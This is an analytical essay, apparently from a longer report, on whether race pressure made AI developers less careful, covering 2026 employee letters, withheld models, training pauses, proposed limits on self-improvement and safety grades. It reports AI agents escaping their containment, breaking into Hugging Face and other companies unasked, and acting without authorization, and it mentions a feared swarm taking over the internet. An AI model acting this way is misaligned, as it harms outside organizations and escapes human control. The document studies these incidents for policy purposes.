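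Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the US Department of War could use its models. The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", a tactic they said would fail if each company knew where the others stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. The department's pressure worked through competition, because a company that refused its terms could expect a rival to take the contract.

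The largest letter came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One early copy lists 1,171 signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher number the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The share of the workforce that signed is unknown because nobody has published how many people could have signed, but it must be fairly small across nearly a dozen firms, given that OpenAI alone had 1,700 employees two years earlier.

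The signatories wrote that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. This statement is better evidence of race pressure than most resignations because Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety signed it, and they help decide how fast their companies move. They also benefit from the claim, since it gives them an excuse for not slowing down.

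The letter was hardly a protest against employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly supported the letter on the day it appeared, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The signatories asked nothing of the companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was skilful, because people could sign without believing it was already time to slow down.

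They disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Schulman, by then at another company, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which nobody would stop alone.

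By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slower pace. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies were still too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). The letter had helped make it respectable for an executive to ask for limits on the whole industry, a much smaller sacrifice for a company than accepting limits alone.

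In late November the complaints turned to the companies' own plans. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

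These people signed nothing and made no joint demand. Their anonymity protects their jobs and shares, but it also hides how many of the two dozen were employees, worked on safety, or came from each company. Their comments about profits expressed a fear about a decision that executives had not yet made. That fear still fits the prediction better than most of the resignations do, because it concerns a choice between powerful models and large sales.

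OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was expensive. Six days after the article appeared, Amodei gave details of a delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to Mills, so the article's publication did not cause it. Employees may have argued for the delay internally before any of them spoke to a journalist.

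## Models held back and training delayed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic kept powerful models from the public and stopped or postponed the training of others, while their sales were growing very fast and their closest rivals were at most a few months behind. If early revenue makes developers less careful, such decisions should have become rarer as revenue grew. Instead, most of the well-documented ones date from 2026, when revenue was highest. They are the strongest evidence against the prediction, provided the companies really gave something up.

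| Decision | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Stated reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | February to June | General release | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Release | Hackers might misuse it |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Followed the break-in at Hugging Face |
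| OpenAI limits Astra's hacking abilities | From 3 September | Full access, except for a small group of testers | The model reached the "Critical" level |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | September, length unclear | Training and evaluation | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Planned release | Unauthorized behaviour |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September, for at least several weeks | Open access | Evaluation |
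| Anthropic delays its next model | November to January | Pretraining | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse is too hard to detect |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | To slow recursive self-improvement |

### Finished models kept from customers

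Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for about four months. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, the company called the model too dangerous for the public in April, and Amodei wrote in October that the restriction had lasted from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knows whether it could have sold the model in February. The size of the lead is Amodei's own estimate.

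Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, although its best model, Mythos, was not on general sale for most of those three months. Revenue might have risen faster if it had been. Still, a frontier developer withheld its best product for months with no obvious damage to its finances, and its customers did not leave in large numbers.

The restriction also had limits as a safety measure. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer that keeps a model from customers can also still use it to build its next model.

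OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the company announced a delay. Axios reported that OpenAI still reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. This limit cost OpenAI much less than withholding the whole model would have, because the company could still sell Astra to people who wanted help with programming or mathematics and lost only the business of those who wanted the strongest security tools. Outsiders can check the limit fairly well by asking the public version for help it is supposed to refuse.

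OpenAI tested the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, internally but held it back. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. By early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had released it. Two months is a long time to withhold an improved model, especially since Anthropic had, in Mowshowitz's view, just taken the lead with Opus 5.5. But the decision may have required less sacrifice than it seems, because an agent that does things its user never authorized is also a bad product. Byrnes had predicted in 2021 that companies would work on this kind of misbehaviour for commercial reasons.

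Google's treatment of Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret. The company limited access when it announced the model on 30 September, and in late October the model was still in its evaluation period. A developer may launch a model in stages to look for dangers, to fix ordinary faults, or because it is short of chips. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan site.

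### Training stopped or postponed

A pause in training can also delay the models a developer uses internally. OpenAI paused training twice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the models it was preparing for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

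The September pause was broader, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders can't easily measure the competitive effect, since it depends on which models OpenAI would have finished and when. The length of the pause is also uncertain. One commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn.

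Anthropic's delay is better documented. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced it on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

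The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) gives a slightly higher total, with dozens already moved and more than 100 others still to move. Rivals would like to hire these employees, who do little to make the next model more capable while they work on safety.

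Less is known about how much computing power Anthropic moved to safety work. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. It has also dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and is gradually replacing software from outside suppliers. A stolen model comes without its safeguards, so it makes sense to finish this work before training a more powerful model.

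During the delay, UA.News reports, Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Products already on sale were unaffected. The earlier six-week example, in which Anthropic lost up to $4.0 billion, does not apply directly, because a late start to pretraining does not reduce sales until the date the finished model would have reached customers. Until then, Anthropic may earn slightly more if it uses the idle chips to serve customers, since it had been paying extra for computing capacity.

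### Did caution come before harm or after it?

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems, mostly while the companies or their contractors were testing the agents' hacking skills. The most serious case was in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

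OpenAI delayed Astra less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, and paused training twice within the following two months. Mythos is the clearest example of caution before harm, because Anthropic held it back over what it thought the model could do, before any of these incidents became public.

Amodei said that Anthropic's pretraining delay was not prompted by an incident or by a credible concern that one had occurred. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that had convinced him AI should advance more slowly. He thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Both statements can be true if Anthropic was responding mainly to a rival's accident rather than one of its own.

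The accidents of 2026 did little damage, and two leading developers then slowed some of their work. This fits Mauricio's 2021 argument about early warnings better than the pessimistic prediction. A fast takeoff might have produced no such warnings. In September, Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

A company that pauses after an accident can also be fixing something it should have fixed earlier. OpenAI had to pause partly because its agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them. If competition had led OpenAI to build those environments in a hurry, it also contributed to the escape and the pause that followed, so the pause is weaker evidence that companies stay cautious under competition.

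The warnings evidently did not lead every developer to slow down, even when its own model had caused an accident. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU. There is no public sign that Google then paused training, and it released new models at a brisk pace that autumn, though it may have improved its safeguards without stopping.

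### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His other reason for wanting a slower pace was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later supported the claim about speed, finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

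He had not supported a pause in 2023, when many people first called for one. He thought developers could have learned little from the extra time because that year's models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He argued that by 2026 researchers could study real examples of dangerous behaviour, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if they used the time well.

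The plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first. That step was to give outside evaluators access to the company similar to an employee's. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei warned that some forms of this cooperation would be legally difficult and need government support. The third was to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

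In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under it, the government could block a company from releasing a dangerous model, using it internally, or even training it. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

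The speed limit, the most concrete of these proposals, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

A fixed wait slows a process proportionally more as the process speeds up. Suppose AI helps a company produce a new generation of models every 60 days, and each generation is needed to start work on the next. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 74 days, an increase of 23%. If AI later shortens the cycle to 20 days, the same wait stretches it to 34 days, an increase of 70%. In practice an older model can keep working during the wait, so the company loses less time than this. The wait is still useful because it barely slows ordinary research while restraining a runaway acceleration.

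Anthropic does much less alone than it wants from everyone. Its voluntary wait is about a fifth as long as the one it proposes to make law, and its six-week delay is less than an eighth of even one extra year. Amodei is open about this difference. He wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution", and that only a law could make all of them comply. One would expect this position from the race models.

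### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published similar ideas that autumn. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that really comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

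−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began to solve long-standing mathematical problems after an upgrade. Pachocki expected more new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be.

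Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them would go beyond until they had better ways to monitor AI. They would then set further limits in the same way. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Pachocki agreed that comparison was difficult and that the measure misses some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

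A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and it asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits.

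OpenAI argued that its September pause showed the need for common standards. It had stopped work without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable rules, and it did not want careful developers to fall behind. OpenAI was plainly describing race pressure, and it had just acted against that pressure. The argument was also convenient, because it let the company present a pause that followed embarrassing security failures as an example of restraint.

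The only thing OpenAI gave up unilaterally as part of these proposals was some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see more clearly from the scores where OpenAI stands, and the company promised to keep publishing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for releasing the scores despite the real disadvantage to itself. Outsiders cannot check the scores because they come from the company's internal code.

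Pachocki is counting on developers to take more care when they know how close their rivals are. The race models give conflicting results on whether they do, so it is uncertain whether the scores will make the race safer.

OpenAI is still trying to automate AI research. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September, lists an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first main goal, along with ways for people to remain involved in the self-improvement loop. The conditions it proposes for that work would take effect once developers agree on them.

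### The case that the delays are marketing

Sceptics point out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders may not see pretraining begin in January either, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches concludes that outsiders cannot audit any part of the schedule. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

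Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. That is plausible, since more than 100 people were changing jobs because of Anthropic's new priorities and many of them must know the real schedule. METR is another possible check, since it worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, when Anthropic was deciding on the delay, and could have learned about the original plan. But its report was about the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. If embedded evaluators get the access Amodei describes, they should be able to confirm the start date in January.

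Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before 30 November. In its prospectus, it told investors on 26 October that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the same fact to two audiences, first as a risk and then as leadership on safety. But the earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because Anthropic made it in a legal filing before its shares went on sale, when investors were most likely to punish it for slower progress.

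Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The pretraining delay affected a model that customers would not have seen for months, so Anthropic's current sales were never at stake. This is the sceptics' best point, but it doesn't apply to Mythos between February and June, when Anthropic was withholding something customers wanted.

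Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the essay. They rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Investors had also known about the delay for a month.

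Tech Trenches lists warnings by Amodei and his colleagues since 2019 and finds that in 2026 each came close to a product launch or a financing event. The author admits that he cannot prove anyone timed the warnings deliberately. The coincidences are less striking because such events were frequent. Anthropic released important models on 1 and 22 September and 9 November, and also filed its prospectus and listed its shares. An essay published on almost any day that autumn would have appeared within about two weeks of one of these events.

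Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more measured objection after the first essay. He agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not think the industry should police itself. A slowdown applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage.

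Others think the proposed law would protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules only the largest laboratories could afford would let them "close the club behind them", in the words of Freedom Bunker. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most small firms. But it would cover a company trying to catch up, which would have to pay for tests and evaluators with far less money than Anthropic has. The waiting period, by contrast, would most restrain the company with the best model.

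Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when people accused it of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Some of what he proposed would be expensive for Anthropic too. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he did not want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points.

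Anthropic's lobbying gives sceptics better evidence than the dates of its essays. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, under the bill the government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead said the company would update the language on state rules, and Amodei's essay six weeks later was much stricter than the bill. He may have changed his mind, or the company may ask for less in private than in public. The legislation it supports in the next Congress should show which explanation is right.

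### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, thinks Anthropic's steps are right but far too small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of those steps. The estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
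|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the legal wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so the later training run produces a better model. Amodei expected this continuing research to make up only part of the lost time, but in Lifland's model it makes up more than nine-tenths. If Lifland is right, the delay does little to slow AI or weaken Anthropic's position.

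His calculation leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if the model arrives on almost the same date. By this estimate, however, the delay barely slows the field as a whole, and the less visible 14-day rule would slow it more if Anthropic kept the rule for years.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make AI safe. He thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slower progress, longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

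### Which decisions gave something up

Holding back Mythos best meets the definition of caution. Anthropic kept a valuable model off the general market for about four months, and probably lost part of its lead, before any of the year's accidents had become public. Other considerations may have forced the decision, as Mowshowitz cautions, and outsiders do not know how much the company would have earned. Even after making a large allowance for both, the sacrifice was much more than symbolic.

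OpenAI's September pause also qualifies, because the company stopped work on its most capable models while rivals continued. It had less choice than Anthropic did with Mythos, since its agents were already escaping their limits. The two-week pause in August is a smaller example. OpenAI gave up some revenue by restricting Astra's hacking abilities, and probably more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, although an unreliable agent might have sold badly or led to lawsuits. Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon may have been cautious, but too little is known about its reasons to count it.

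Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay was a modest sacrifice, since the company may have lost only a few days of progress. Moving more than 100 specialists to safety work may set the company back more, especially if they stay on that work after January. The 14-day wait won't slow Anthropic until it has a new frontier model that its researchers want to use immediately. How much the company loses from the hold on general releases depends on how long the hold lasts.

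The proposals for common limits have so far required almost no sacrifice from the people and companies making them, except that OpenAI disclosed scores it could have kept secret. Amodei and Altman have said which limits they would accept if everyone else had to accept them too. A company under strong race pressure would have good reason to say the same.

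## Other explanations and the weight of the evidence

Nobody has observed OpenAI or Anthropic without rivals or without revenue, so nobody knows how careful they would have been. Their own past is a poor comparison, because before 2023 they had little formal testing or written policy to weaken. Anthropic published the first safety framework almost ten months after ChatGPT set off the commercial race, so developers were already competing when they made nearly all the commitments they later loosened.

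Trends in safety work can also mislead, because they don't show what a developer would have done without rivals. Suppose a developer's safety work rises from 2 units to 5 as its models become more dangerous. If it would have risen to 8 without rivals, competition has reduced caution even though the figure went up every year. If it would have risen only to 3, competition has increased caution, perhaps because recruits and customers wanted it.

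Competition and revenue also need to be assessed separately, because a company can rush to keep up with a rival when neither sells anything, and fast-growing sales can make a company careless even without a rival.

### Rivalry with China

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Altman called the new competition "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

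Google published its competitor clause about two weeks after R1's release, and OpenAI published its own in April. The shock may have influenced both, but it cannot explain what came earlier. Google loosened its reviews in early 2023, OpenAI compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024, and Anthropic's footnote about less careful rivals dates from October 2024.

Competition with China also can't explain reluctance to accept a short delay, because Chinese developers are too far behind. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer leads its nearest American rival by two months and its nearest Chinese rival by eight, a three-month delay puts it behind the American company but still five months ahead of the Chinese one. Competition with China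 explains much better why executives reject an open-ended pause, and Amodei gives it as a reason for rejecting one.

Some of the pressure from China is commercial competition, since Chinese companies sell similar products for less. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies asked for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thought the companies had real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". If she is right, competition can lead companies to call publicly for caution, which makes such calls even weaker evidence that the companies are cautious.

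### The US government's turn against regulation

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Timing alone therefore cannot show whether a change in developers' conduct in early 2025 was a response to DeepSeek, the new government or both.

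Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the voluntary commitments companies made in 2023 remained in place after Biden's order ended. But those commitments carried no penalties and nobody monitored them.

Weaker regulation lets a company be less careful without giving it a reason to be. In the earlier example of two firms in a growing market, weaker regulation lowers *L*, the cost of accidents to a hasty firm, but the firm still rushes only because it can take customers from its rival. The government's turn therefore complements commercial competition as an explanation more than it replaces it. The turn probably matters most for Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, because a company that expects no law to restrain its rivals has less reason to promise restraint itself.

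It does not explain why developers held models back later that year. In September Trump said that people calling for a slower pace were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed some of their work.

### The race to self-improving AI

Some executives believe that the first company whose AI can build better AI will gain a lead that nobody can close. A company whose executives believe this would hurry even if it had no customers. This is the most serious alternative to commercial pressure as an explanation, because it explains why developers were already racing in 2023 and 2024, when most of them earned little.

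*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a prize of this kind speeds developers up. In its model, three competing laboratories pass through the takeoff period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% if they coordinate. Removing the contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closes more than 90% of that gap. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its resources on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

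These figures do not show that a prize drove real companies. The model assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, calculates how much of their speed other motives can explain, and attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder could include the effect of anything else that makes companies hurry, such as fear of losing this year's customers. The prize may also be partly commercial, since the winner could expect enormous sales.

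Better evidence comes from METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic's accelerating progress. METR is the "independent monitoring group" that the Associated Press mentioned on 30 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

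The models behind this acceleration were not on sale, although Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. If the company had cared only about current sales, it would have wanted to sell its best models as soon as it could. Using them internally first makes more sense for a company that wants to build their successors quickly, though it also makes sense for one that considers them unsafe to release. Withholding a product delays those successors less than pausing research does. Most of the decisions to hold back finished models in 2026 are therefore consistent with a race towards self-improvement that had not slowed, but the pauses in training are harder to reconcile with it.

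The report also contains direct evidence that competition limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by saying that the details were "commercially sensitive" and might show others how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is about safety, but both reasons depend on Anthropic having rivals. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

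Even an observer inside both Anthropic and OpenAI might struggle to separate the two races, because investors were buying a share of both present sales and the hoped-for prize. In June 2026, three days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders described their plan for an automated researcher, and the company disclosed its own filing the same day.

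### Better knowledge of the risks

Companies may have dropped some precautions because they turned out to be unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than ChatGPT, because it feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation and spam. It released the full version nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding a similar model today would be unnecessary.

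The same explanation fits some later changes, such as Anthropic's decision to test every six months instead of every three so that it could test better, but it fits others badly. If research had shown that AI persuasion was a minor risk, one would expect developers to reach similar conclusions, but Google began tracking manipulation after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, no one had shown that automated AI research was safe, and Anthropic's staff were finding the danger harder to rule out.

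Knowledge explains the extra caution of 2026 much better. Business Standard attributes the change in the debate partly to new evidence from the incidents of 2026, which involved real systems rather than the hypothetical ones discussed earlier. Amodei gives the same reason for changing his mind since 2023. His account is convenient for him because it implies he was right both times, but he did change his position after the evidence changed.

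### Growth and disorganization

A company that doubles its staff in a year will make mistakes whatever its rivals do. OpenAI lost control of several groups of agents for weeks during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Hindustan Times, and at first nobody noticed that the agents had broken in. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular accidentally left test systems connected to the internet when they should have isolated them. The companies didn't know what was happening, so they don't seem to have knowingly accepted these risks in order to win.

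Disorganization can explain accidents, missed deadlines and late documents, but not a developer's deliberate change to the wording of a safety policy or a launch party arranged before the safety tests have begun. Random mistakes should also sometimes make tests longer than planned, but the complaints from OpenAI's testers are all about tests that were too short.

This explanation suggests another way money could reduce caution. Revenue pays for more staff, more computing power and more frequent releases, and the people responsible for safety lose track of them. A monopolist growing at the same speed could have the same problem, though without rivals it would have less reason to grow so fast. If growth is to blame, better management would help even while the race continued, whereas a company that cuts tests to beat a rival needs different incentives.

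### Developers under similar pressure

Developers facing similar competitive pressure take different levels of care, so competition does not determine everything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades in the table. The last column shows the change in each company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses.

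| Developer | Safety score, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 to July 2026 | Transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ to C+ | Down 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ to C | Down 14 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C to C | Down 6 (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D to D+ | Down 29 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D to D− | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− to D− | 26 when first scored |
| xAI | 0.65 | D to F | 14 when first scored |
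| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D to F | 32 when first scored |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F when first graded | Down 37 |

Anthropic and xAI train models under the same federal government and compete for the same chips and researchers. Anthropic's score is four times xAI's, so a company's leaders and culture must matter a great deal. The three highest scorers average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. Across companies, high revenue goes with more care, the opposite of what a simple version of the prediction implies.

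A rich company can employ people to write policies and answer questionnaires, both of which the index rewards, so the grades do not show that revenue makes companies careful. A weaker developer's models may also need fewer precautions. The pattern fits the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind, although Meta improved while it was behind. The grades also depend on the judgement of a panel that included campaigners for stricter regulation.

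Changes over time are more informative. The Future of Life Institute found in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. The four companies have different leaders and sources of revenue but moved in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause. Competition is an obvious candidate, but so are the approach of dangerous capabilities and the lack of regulation. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, so it missed nearly all the 2026 decisions to hold models back.

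An earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), describes a growing divide between the three leaders and the rest. This complicates both the race-to-the-bottom and race-to-the-top explanations, because either kind of race should bring companies' practices closer together.

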